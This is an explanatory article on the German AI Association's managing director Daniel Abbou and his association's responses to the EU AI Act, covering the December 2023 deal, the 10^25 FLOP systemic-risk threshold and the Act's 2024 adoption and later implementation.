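# Daniel Abbou's reaction to the EU AI Act deal of December 2023 and its adoption in 2024

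## Who Daniel Abbou speaks for, and the dispute before the deal

Daniel Abbou is the managing director of the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), an industry body for companies that develop or apply artificial intelligence. He and the association argued publicly over the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, negotiated the text with the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. They reached a political agreement on the night of 8 December 2023. The talks had stalled in the preceding weeks over whether the law should bind companies that build large AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, or only companies that use them.

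### The association and its members

Abbou has run the association since 1 May 2020. He was previously a press spokesman at several finance and economics ministries and deputy spokesman for the state government of Baden-Württemberg, according to the author's note in *Wird der AI Act zum Innovationsmotor oder zur Innovationsbremse?*, his April 2024 article for the Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung, the German actuaries' association. Before that, he covered new technologies as a television and radio journalist.

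The association lobbies the federal government, the Bundestag and the EU institutions. In its first entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbyists, it reported 393 members on 30 August 2023 (*Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V.*, 2023). Most were start-ups and small or medium-sized companies. Large corporations could not join until the KI Bundesverband changed its statutes, as it announced in *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026). By then it counted more than 650 members. In its June 2026 Lobbyregister entry, the association named membership fees as its main source of income and reported lobbying costs of 70,001 to 80,000 euros for 2025.

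Those members had money at stake in the AI Act, though not all in the same clauses. A few built large models. Many more were downstream providers, which build their own AI systems on someone else's model, and removing a duty from the model builder could easily shift it to them.

### A law organised by use, and a technology without one

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product safety law, in which a company's obligations depend on what its system is for. The law bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency in some other cases and leaves most software alone. High-risk systems are those used in listed sensitive areas, such as employment or education, and those in products that other safety laws already cover. The Commission expected them to make up no more than 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications. According to *Regulating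 Foundation Models in the AI Act*, it offered this estimate to answer critics who feared overregulation of a young market.

Companies in the high-risk group face considerable work. Alexander Thamm, whose firm builds AI applications for industrial customers, described one case in *Towards the finish line*, a KI Bundesverband position paper from July 2023. The firm was developing a sensor system that lets robots in warehouses and hospitals detect people, objects and spilled liquids. Thamm wrote that under the proposed law it would need a risk management process, logs of the modelling work, technical documentation for an outside audit, human oversight, and evidence of accuracy and cybersecurity, on top of a conformity assessment under existing machinery rules.

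In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Abbou later called the release the AI industry's "iPhone moment". ChatGPT ran on a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. People in the 2023 debate usually called this a foundation model, and the final law calls it a general-purpose AI model. Such a model has no single intended purpose, since it can draft advertising copy in one product and answer patients' questions in another, so a law that sorts systems by purpose has no obvious place for it. If lawmakers regulate only the final use, a small company with a medical chatbot has to vouch for a model it did not build and cannot inspect. Regulating the model instead means that its developer has to guard against uses it may never hear of.

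The Commission's 2021 draft contained no rules on such models. Successive Council presidencies added some (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*). Parliament's version of 14 June 2023 went further, adding an Article 28b with duties for every foundation model, whatever its use. These included data governance, technical documentation and requirements on energy use.

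### Abbou's position in June 2023

Abbou objected the same day, in a KI Bundesverband press release of 14 June 2023. He said Parliament's rules would burden European AI companies with "dangerously high" compliance costs and considerable liability risks. He also said they would put the emergence of European foundation models in acute danger and merely give large US technology companies a further competitive advantage. The association suggested a general duty to label AI-generated content instead. Jörg Bienert, then its president, made the release's other complaints, including that the Act's definition of AI was broad enough to cover rule-based spreadsheets.

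Later that month Abbou and Bienert signed an open letter to the EU institutions, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023). The roughly 160 signatories included the heads of Siemens and Deutsche Telekom and the three founders of Mistral AI, a French model developer. They repeated the points about compliance costs and liability and predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw their capital. They called the need for proper regulation undeniable and named transparency, labelling and safety tests before release as matters to examine. But they objected to writing detailed obligations into law while so little was known about the risks. They wanted the law to state broad principles and an EU-level expert body to apply them, adjusting as the technology changed.

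Abbou put no figure on the costs, and it would have been hard to find one. The association pointed out in its July paper that the Commission's original impact assessment had not covered the new rules on models. This supports the charge that lawmakers were acting without an estimate, but it doesn't show that the costs would be dangerous. In the same paper, Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German model developer Aleph Alpha, made the more specific objection that a developer cannot reduce risks or prevent unlawful content without knowing what its customers intend to do with the model.

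In a foreword to the paper, Bienert gave the reasoning behind the claimed advantage for American companies. He wrote that big technology companies could cope with any regulation and would even ask for more of it, because it keeps competitors out. Some of their conduct that year does not fit this argument. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, signed the open letter alongside Abbou. In a lobbying paper on the plans for models, Google (2023) asked lawmakers to confine the rules for general-purpose AI to high-risk applications and to leave the most advanced models to a code of practice, a position close to the association's. A large company can oppose rules even if they would harm its smaller rivals much more. But these examples give little support to the idea that American firms were hoping for strict model rules.

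### The autumn dispute

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission spent the second half of 2023 in trilogues, the meetings where they settle the final text of a law. Spain held the Council presidency and sought a compromise. In its paper for the 24 October session, it proposed three tiers: transparency duties for all foundation models, further duties for "very capable" ones, and a third set for general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

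The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) was one industry response. The forum, an umbrella group that includes the German association, wrote it with the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. They did not oppose tiers as such, but they rejected training computation as the way to identify the most capable models and preferred to distinguish models by openness. Developers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide for downstream providers would have few other duties, while those that kept their model closed would face outside testers before release and independent auditors afterwards.

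According to Kohn and van Neerven, agreement on some form of tiers looked likely after the October session, and Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules for all models. The talks broke down on 9 November. At a meeting of a Council technical committee, representatives of several governments opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's side reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the German and French governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies, especially Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

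Germany, France and Italy set out their position in writing on 18 November, proposing "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes this as codes of conduct that companies would join voluntarily but that would bind them once they signed. Developers would publish a model card for each foundation model, describing how it works, what it can do and its limits. There would be no sanctions at first, and according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), the three governments would consider them only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper study of what had gone wrong. They justified this approach by the Act's original logic. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, said Europe had to regulate "the applications and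 not the technology" if it wanted to compete at the top, as ITPro reported in *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*.

Parliament still wanted binding duties for all developers, with heavier ones for the strongest models, and one of its officials told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". On 19 November the Commission tried to mediate with its own draft, which kept two tiers. It made model cards compulsory for all general-purpose models and added monitoring duties for those posing a systemic risk. Systemic risk is the law's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Kohn and van Neerven judged the draft much softer than the earlier texts, and it became the new basis for the talks.

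### The case for binding rules

Critics of the three governments argued largely on economic grounds, as Abbou did. Daniel Privitera, head of the Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA), a German think tank, said in an interview with Visser (2023), *AI Act*, that he wanted strict rules for the strongest models only, and that letting developers in the United States write their own rules would harm Europe. Abbou's June warning is much weaker against Privitera's proposal, because it would not affect most small European developers, whereas the article Abbou was criticizing covered every foundation model.

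Kris Shrishak, who wrote *Not regulating AI should be out of the question* as a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, was more concerned about the companies that use models. Shrishak argued that small companies cannot build on general-purpose systems if OpenAI, Google and Mistral do not assess, document and fix the risks in them. For example, a healthcare provider whose chatbot gives patients false information may well be held responsible for fixing it, but has no access to the data it would need. In Shrishak's view, an exemption for model developers would therefore help a couple of start-ups, harm all the other small firms and leave the existing US companies dominant. Abbou had predicted that regulation would lead to the same American dominance.

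Which of them was right depended on what sort of AI industry Europe would have. Leicht (2023) argued in *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation* that Europe would probably not produce globally competitive model developers and that its AI companies would remain mostly downstream. Duties placed on model developers would then fall largely on foreign firms and relieve European ones. Anyone who expected Aleph Alpha or Mistral to catch up had reason to reject this forecast.

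On 1 December, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) assessed the cost of the lighter duties. They rated most of the possible disclosures on their list as "minimal cost", since developers already hold the information for their own purposes, and challenged companies that complained of expense to name the items they found onerous. Their estimate left out legal staff and covered a shorter list than the Article 28b that Abbou had attacked. They also declined to price the heavier duties for high-impact models. The estimate still suggests that a company able to train a large model could afford basic transparency.

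### The statement of 30 November 2023

By then the association had to take a position on the three-government paper. Bitkom, the larger German digital industry association, backed the proposal outright. The German AI Association (2023) was more guarded in its statement of 30 November. The statement doesn't quote Abbou or anyone else by name.

The association agreed with Berlin, Paris and Rome that the Act should concentrate on high-risk applications and not regulate the technology itself. It warned against obligations that would impose prohibitive costs on European developers or force them to disclose trade secrets. It also opposed a special class of models with "systemic risk" and wanted copyright left to existing law. These positions suited the model developers among its members.

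Most of the association's members used the models, it said, and these companies were often too small to handle heavy compliance work. Without adequate documentation from the developer, a company using a model in a high-risk field would have to pay for costly safeguards of its own and would still face a liability risk it could not manage. Sina Youn of super.AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract information from documents, had already raised this concern in the July paper, describing having to "hope" that OpenAI would meet its obligations in time and asking who would be liable if it did not.

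The association added that a lack of information about a model's abilities could hurt European developers too. Customers might stay away or choose suppliers rich enough to promise to cover any legal claims. In June Abbou had described liability as a burden that regulation would create. Five months later the association was describing a liability that existed anyway and would fall on the weaker party without rules.

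The association therefore took a position between the two camps and asked for a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for a clearly defined set of model developers, with documentation that downstream providers could rely on. On that point it was closer to Shrishak than to the idea of codes without sanctions, although Shrishak also wanted developers to fix the risks they found. The association called the Act important legislation overall and urged the negotiators to finish by the end of the year, as long as haste did not leave companies with an unclear text.

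### The agreement of 8 December

The final trilogue began on 6 December and took 37 hours. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, announced the outcome on the night of 8 December. Developers of all general-purpose AI models would have to meet transparency requirements, and developers of powerful models with systemic impact would face stricter requirements, including duties to assess and tackle the risks those models pose. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), he said that developers would have to share important information with downstream providers, many of them small companies, and that firms breaking the rules would face tough penalties.

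The three governments had failed to keep binding duties for models out of the law. The association got the documentation its downstream members had asked for, but the deal also created the special class of "systemic risk" models that the association had opposed eight days earlier. The negotiators chose training computation as the first test of which models belong in that class.

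## The December 2023 verdict and the compute threshold

The German AI Association responded on 10 December 2023, two days after the deal and before there was a final text. In *EU AI Act* (2023), it welcomed the agreement as a decisive step towards legal certainty and common rules across the EU. It said the deal largely followed the Spanish presidency's recent proposals and in some respects took "a lighter touch" than Parliament's opening position, which Abbou had attacked in June. It still had "several reservations", the most detailed of which concerned general-purpose AI models.

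This was mild by the standards of German industry. A day earlier, Bitkom's chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, had called the compromise a shop-window success at the expense of business and society and said it went too far on generative AI (Bitkom, 2023).

The association's statement quotes Robert Kilian, a board member, and Jörg Bienert, the president, but not Abbou. Kilian said the technical negotiators and the Commission now had to find robust criteria for the rules on foundation models and high-risk applications. Kilian also wanted to check how much information model developers would have to pass on to downstream providers, and regretted that the deal contained no commitment to EU funding for AI research. Bienert said regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments where companies can test AI systems before launch) would not settle the worries of private developers and their investors about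 getting products to market.

Abbou came closest to giving a personal verdict four months later, in the April 2024 article for the Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung. He called the final Act a compromise with elements "we can live with", but wrote that in some places it was not acceptably proportionate. He named the sections on high-risk applications and general-purpose AI, where he thought the Act sometimes became blanket regulation of a technology and lost sight of applications and their risks. The association had used almost the same words in a statement of 23 January 2024, but wrote "generative AI" where Abbou wrote "General Purpose AI" (KI Bundesverband, 2024). The article doesn't mention training computation, so the detailed case against the compute threshold is the association's.

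### How the final rule works

The Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the main ones: technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a detailed public summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two.

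Models with systemic risk get no such exemption, and their providers have four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, monitor and report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model against cyberattacks.

One of two ways a model can enter this upper tier is by having "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure directly, so the law uses training computation as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps. The Commission's *Recital 111* page explains that this count covers all computation meant to improve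 the model before release, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out how a provider can contest the presumption. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the upper tier.

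The second way in is designation. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to take account of the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training;
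- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used, or a proxy such as cost, time or energy;
- the types of input and output;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

Only the criterion on market reach includes a figure. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

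The Commission can also amend the threshold, add benchmarks and update Annex XIII through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. In November 2023, the Council wanted the Commission to define the top tier within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself, as Kohn and van Neerven reported. The negotiators settled the dispute by putting a threshold in the Act and letting the Commission revise it.

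Abbou's description of blanket technology regulation is partly accurate, because the basic duties apply to a general-purpose model whatever anyone uses it for. But *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* finds no substantial break with the Act's risk-based approach. It argues that systemic risks are not tied to any one application, and that the rules target a small number of developers while helping everyone who builds on their models. Because the association had itself asked on 30 November for basic documentation duties, the complaint about proportionality is strongest against the upper tier, where it depends on which models the threshold covers.

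### What changed in the last round

The association wrote that the final trilogue had "tightened" the compute threshold, but gave no figures. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November, the Spanish presidency set the presumption at 10^26 FLOP. By 7 December the negotiators' compromise text had lowered it to 10^25, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which relayed a Euractiv report. The association almost certainly meant this change, which let a model enter the upper tier with a tenth of the computation. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* points out that the new figure was also a tenth of the reporting threshold in that autumn's US executive order. The German version of the association's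 statement, the KI Bundesverband's *EU AI Act* (2023), leaves out the remark about tightening.

Other changes between the November draft and the final Act had the opposite effect, making the rules more lenient for small developers with modest but popular models. Under the draft, a model with 10,000 registered business users would have been presumed to have a significant market impact and placed in the upper tier, however little computation its training took. In the Act, this is only one of the criteria for designating a model as upper-tier. The draft also required every provider of a general-purpose model to run standardised evaluations, which the Act requires only for the upper tier.

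### Three objections to the threshold

The association had three objections to the Act's criteria for identifying models with systemic risk. It argued that models were becoming smaller and needed less hardware, so computation was a poor guide to risk. It also argued that the other criteria were mostly too vague for a provider to know whether its model qualified. Finally, it argued that lawmakers would have to keep updating the criteria as the technology changed, so companies would not get the predictable, future-proof framework they needed.

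The European AI Forum, the association's umbrella group, had raised an earlier version of the first objection in October. It warned that a specific metric would be easy to circumvent. It also wrote that the number of operations used in training had no impact on a model's potential risk and no correlation with its capabilities, which was too strong. More computation generally does make models more capable, and developers spend enormous sums on it for that reason. Recital 111 of the Act describes training computation only as "one of the relevant approximations" of capability. The association's December wording, about a trend towards smaller models, was easier to defend.

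Two models from 2024 show how the approximation can fail. For most language models, training computation is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × training tokens (words or pieces of words). The factor is 6 because each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

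6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters in total but activates only 37 billion of them for any one token, and only the active ones count in the formula. DeepSeek trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is about a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of the figure for Llama. Yet DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it ran. The law therefore presumes systemic risk only in Llama, the weaker model on those benchmarks. The formula leaves out fine-tuning and synthetic data, but DeepSeek-V3 would exceed the threshold only if these had roughly tripled its total.

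The Commission could still designate a model like DeepSeek-V3 based on its benchmark results or number of users. But it would have to rely on the open-ended criteria that the association also objected to.

### What efficiency does to a fixed number

The gap between these two models is part of a general trend in which developers get the same performance from less and less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later, 2.8 × 10^23 after two years, and 4.6 × 10^22 after three, a 216-fold reduction.

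This calculation is rough because it assumes the rate stayed constant and applied equally to large and small models. But even a much slower rate would leave a fixed threshold well out of date within three years. Soon after the deal, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* had predicted that a compute threshold would "decay over time".

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that recent growth in model capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation used to train them had typically been too high, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company should have notified the Commission.

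This supports the association's point that computation is an unreliable guide, but it also undermines the complaint about tightening. If the negotiators had kept the November draft's threshold of 10^26, the presumption would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B or most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Whether efficiency gains justify raising or lowering the threshold depends on the purpose of the upper tier. If the tier exists to catch the most advanced models at a given time, the threshold should probably rise. Leading developers benefit from the same techniques and often use more computation too, so a model that matches the best of 2023 is no longer near the frontier. If the tier exists to catch models above a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help with a serious cyberattack, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less computation to achieve. The Act's definition of high-impact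 capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours the first reading. The association did not say which purpose it had in mind.

### Whether the objections fit together

The association wanted a rule that tracks risk and that companies can predict, but these aims are hard to combine. A compute threshold is crude, but a start-up can work out before training whether it will exceed it. Benchmarks and user counts may be better measures of a model's impact, but a developer learns them only after training, and someone has to keep the benchmarks current. The association called criteria such as the number of business users "more robust and durable", then complained in the same sentence that many of the criteria were vague and would need continual updating. The complaint about vagueness was fair, since six of the seven criteria include no figure.

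Its members probably would not have been better off without the threshold either. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission put the cost of training a model at 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. Very few German start-ups could reach that level by accident. A test based on the number of business users would be riskier for them, since a small firm could meet it simply by selling well.

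The objections are consistent as an argument against having any upper tier, which was the association's position on 30 November. But the observation about smaller models is awkward for that position, because if a small model can be dangerous, the obvious remedy is to cover more models.

On the same day as the association's statement, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), welcomed the deal but judged the 10^25 threshold too high (Hacker 2023, *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*). To his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 by delegated act, which would cover models such as GPT-3.5 and the Claude and Bard of the time. DeepSeek-V3 would also have exceeded the lower threshold.

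Hacker also called the basic duties for all models "toothless" because they amounted to little more than transparency and copyright rules. He wanted cybersecurity requirements, safeguards against illegal content and mandatory adversarial testing for every foundation model, because smaller ones could also help people write malware or plan biological and chemical attacks. He argued that it made more economic sense for a developer to fix a fault once at the source than for a thousand downstream providers to each fix it. He cited an estimate that compliance would add only about 1 per cent to the development costs of a model in the 10^24 class.

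Hacker's strongest argument is that faults should be fixed at the source, which matches what the association had said on behalf of its downstream members. His figure of 10^24 is harder to defend, because it is still a count of operations and would become outdated just as quickly as 10^25. He went further on open models, recommending that developers not release quite capable ones, at around 10^23 FLOP, for download, because users can easily remove the safety measures. Many small companies build on downloadable models, so this would probably have hurt the association's members more than anything in the Act.

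### The threshold since 2023

In its July 2025 guidelines, which explained the rules in more detail, the European Commission (2025) kept the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that a provider contesting the presumption must base its argument on the model's capabilities.

The guidelines also introduced a second, lower threshold for deciding whether something is a general-purpose AI model at all. The Commission looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training computation and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level and another 126 possible cases. By the calculation above, efficiency gains could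 by now let a developer match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using less than 10^23, and so fall below the Commission's threshold for even the basic duties.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold was becoming outdated because it missed efficient models and caught a growing number of models that were no longer exceptional.

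The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, and there is no sign that it has changed since. The association had expected constant updates to make the law unpredictable. The figure has instead stayed the same for three years, though companies cannot predict when the Commission will revise it or in which direction. The association's complaint about vague criteria has proved more accurate, because the Commission has postponed making them more precise.

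A model's tier has had larger consequences since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on the most advanced models. It can demand access to a model for testing, fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission describes technical talks with providers as its first choice, and says that most of the relevant companies have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

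## Why Abbou accepted the law in 2024 while criticising it

When the AI Act came close to failing in January 2024, the association advised against rejecting it, despite disliking much of the text. Abbou took a similar position under his own name that spring. He also demanded that the EU put as much effort into funding AI as it had into regulating it.

### The leak and Germany's hesitation

Six weeks after the December deal, the text was still not public. On 22 January 2024, Luca Bertuzzi, then technology editor at Euractiv, published a leaked 892-page version, which was that long because it set the institutions' earlier positions beside the draft agreement. Laura Caroli, an adviser in the European Parliament, then shared a 258-page consolidated version, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*. Governments had reportedly received the document only the day before,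 and Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024) gave 2 February as the expected date of their ambassadors' vote on it.

The KI Bundesverband welcomed the leak. In *Veröffentlichung des finalen Textes des AI Act* (23 January 2024), it wrote that there was finally a reliable text after weeks of confusion. It also prematurely described the legislative process as complete.

The Council approves laws like this one by qualified majority, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and a few large countries can block a text together. Germany's governing coalition could not agree how to vote. The Social Democrats and Greens supported the deal, while the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP) resisted it, above all in Volker Wissing's digital ministry. Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported that the Chancellery had stepped in by 29 January.

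According to Mangin's *Artificial intelligence*, Berlin and Paris feared that strict rules would hurt their leading AI companies and wanted to revisit the question of general-purpose AI. Some German representatives objected instead that the Act did not ban biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places. In *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024), staff from Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, wrote that there was no evidence Germany had fought for such a ban in the negotiations.

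### A flawed law or no law

The KI Bundesverband (2024) reacted on 26 January with "some astonishment" to the dispute in Berlin. It remained critical of parts of the Act, especially the definition of AI, but asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage. With European elections due in June and a new Commission to follow, a delay could leave companies in the conventional economy uncertain for months about the AI products they were introducing. The association doubted that sending a political signal justified that uncertainty. If the Act passed, it wanted quick clarifications and adjustments. It added that surveillance of public spaces was mainly a security policy issue and should be settled separately.

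The complaint about the definition went back to the July 2023 position paper, which lists Abbou among its authors. In it, the KI Bundesverband proposed that only systems whose model comes from training on external data should count as AI. The final Act instead refers to a system's ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12 excludes systems that merely execute rules written by people, which addresses Bienert's example of the rule-based spreadsheet. The Act still covers some systems that reason from knowledge experts have encoded by hand, which the association's definition would have left out. But a broad definition by itself adds few obligations for a company, since most duties apply only to certain kinds of AI system. It was a weak reason to block the whole law, and the association didn't treat it as sufficient.

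appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, made the same case a day later in nearly the same words. It added that member states would probably pass their own laws if the Act failed, leaving companies with a patchwork of national rules (appliedAI's *Stellungnahme zum EU AI Act* (2024)). This makes the argument stronger, because the uncertainty would then outlast the delay.

An industry body also had reason to want the opposite. EDRi expected the June elections to move Parliament to the right, and thought the new institutions might split up the Act and pass weaker rules on general-purpose AI, or none. Abbou's association had spent a year asking for lighter rules on these models. It still preferred adoption, probably because of who its members are. A start-up that sells AI to manufacturers can lose business while its customers wait to find out what the law will require, and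 a better law two years later may come too late for it.

The assumption that adoption would bring certainty was doubtful. On 30 January Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said German approval could improve the legal certainty companies urgently needed (Bitkom 2024). But on 2 February Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, said the Act in its current form would hardly do so, because too much depended on how member states applied it. She also said some requirements duplicated or even contradicted existing rules for machinery and medical devices (Bitkom's *Umsetzung des AI Acts entscheidet über Europas Chancen bei KI* (2024)).

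For high-risk systems, later events support Dehmel. The bodies writing the harmonised standards missed two deadlines in 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026). In June 2026 Parliament approved postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 "to prevent legal uncertainty", according to its press release. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) says that Brussels had only gained more time. The bans and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in 2025. Rejecting the law would have left all of this open, so the association's comparison still holds, but adoption gave its members in the high-risk group much less certainty than the association had hoped for.

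### From Wissing's retreat to the final vote

Wissing gave way on 30 January and called the result "an acceptable compromise". Ersen, Rinke and Chambers (2024) reported in *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* that he said he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized businesses but gave no details. On 2 February the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously, according to the German economics ministry, BMWK (2024). A source told Agence Europe that there had been few last-minute changes (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*). The weeks of German resistance apparently changed little in the text. The ministry nevertheless credited the government with limiting the duties for general-purpose models, a claim that fits the government's lobbying in autumn 2023 better than the dispute in January.

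Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Euronews 2024). The Council approved it on 21 May, and Abbou turned that day to the need for uniform implementation (KI Bundesverband 2024). The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August.

In the unsigned part of its press release on Parliament's vote, *Plenarabstimmung des AI Acts im Europaparlament* (2024), the KI Bundesverband warned that implementation would decide whether the Act became a success or an economic obstacle and "bureaucratic monster". Abbou, quoted in the same release, said that after years of concentrating "almost exclusively" on regulation, the EU had "an obligation to focus just as comprehensively on how it can invest" in European AI. Otherwise, he said, its goal of promoting innovation through the Act would become "a hugely missed opportunity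 for Germany and Europe".

Abbou was repeating a demand that the association had made in similar words in its statement of 23 January. He also exaggerated when he suggested that the EU had been concerned almost exclusively with rules. On 24 January the Commission had announced a package for AI start-ups that included access to European supercomputers. It expected the package to generate about 4 billion euros of public and private investment by 2027, a small sum by the standards of the largest American technology companies.

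### The case Abbou made in April

In his article for the Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung, Abbou accepted that Europe needed to regulate AI and that its use had to be consistent with democratic values. But he wanted lawmakers to keep asking how much they could regulate without stifling innovation. He wrote that the public debate often overlooked that AI could take repetitive work off doctors and lawyers, ease the shortage of skilled workers and help fight climate change.

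Abbou could live with parts of the compromise but thought its high-risk rules were disproportionate, though he gave no example. The July 2023 paper gave several, including one from Retorio, a company whose software uses video training to identify employees' behavioural difficulties. Retorio feared that even a course on following company rules would count as high-risk because it concerned employment. Instead of such blanket categories, the association wanted to compare AI systems with people, so that a system posing no more risk than a person doing the same task would face no stricter rules.

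This test is attractive but would be hard to apply, because few employers know how often their human recruiters make unfair decisions. One widely sold system can also repeat the same error at hundreds of companies, while a recruiter's bias affects only the applicants that recruiter sees.

The negotiators chose a different remedy, an exception in Article 6 of the final Act. A system in a listed sensitive area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exception never applies to systems that profile individuals, so a product like Retorio's may not qualify. The final high-risk rules were therefore narrower than those the association had criticised in 2023, but Abbou doesn't discuss the difference in his article.

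The second half of the article is about dependence on foreign technology. Abbou cited a 2021 study in which only about 6 per cent of German companies used AI, and named privacy concerns about non-European models as one of the main reasons. By March 2024 the figure was 13 per cent, according to Bitkom's *AI Act noch viele Fragen offen* (2024), although the two surveys may not be directly comparable. Abbou also cited the 2023 feasibility study by LEAM (Large European AI Models), an initiative the association had launched to get such models built in Europe. The study found that about 73 per cent of the foundation models on the market came from the United States and 15 per cent from China.

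Abbou concluded that Europe was heading for a "dangerous and irreversible" dependence. A count of models doesn't measure how good they are or how many people use them, but few observers would dispute the American lead. That lead existed before the AI Act was finished, so the law cannot have caused it. The figures support his call for investment much better than his warning about overregulation.

Abbou compared the effort required with the Zeitenwende, the turn in German defence policy after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That turn included a special fund of 100 billion euros for the armed forces, but Abbou named no sum for AI.

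### "Unrealistic" doomsday scenarios

Abbou ended by writing that the association's central demand was for the EU to think ahead and avoid "unrealistic doomsday scenarios" in political debate. He wanted a practical law that reduced real risks. Bienert had complained of "unrealistic doom and gloom" in his foreword to the July 2023 paper. Neither said which scenarios he meant or why they were unrealistic.

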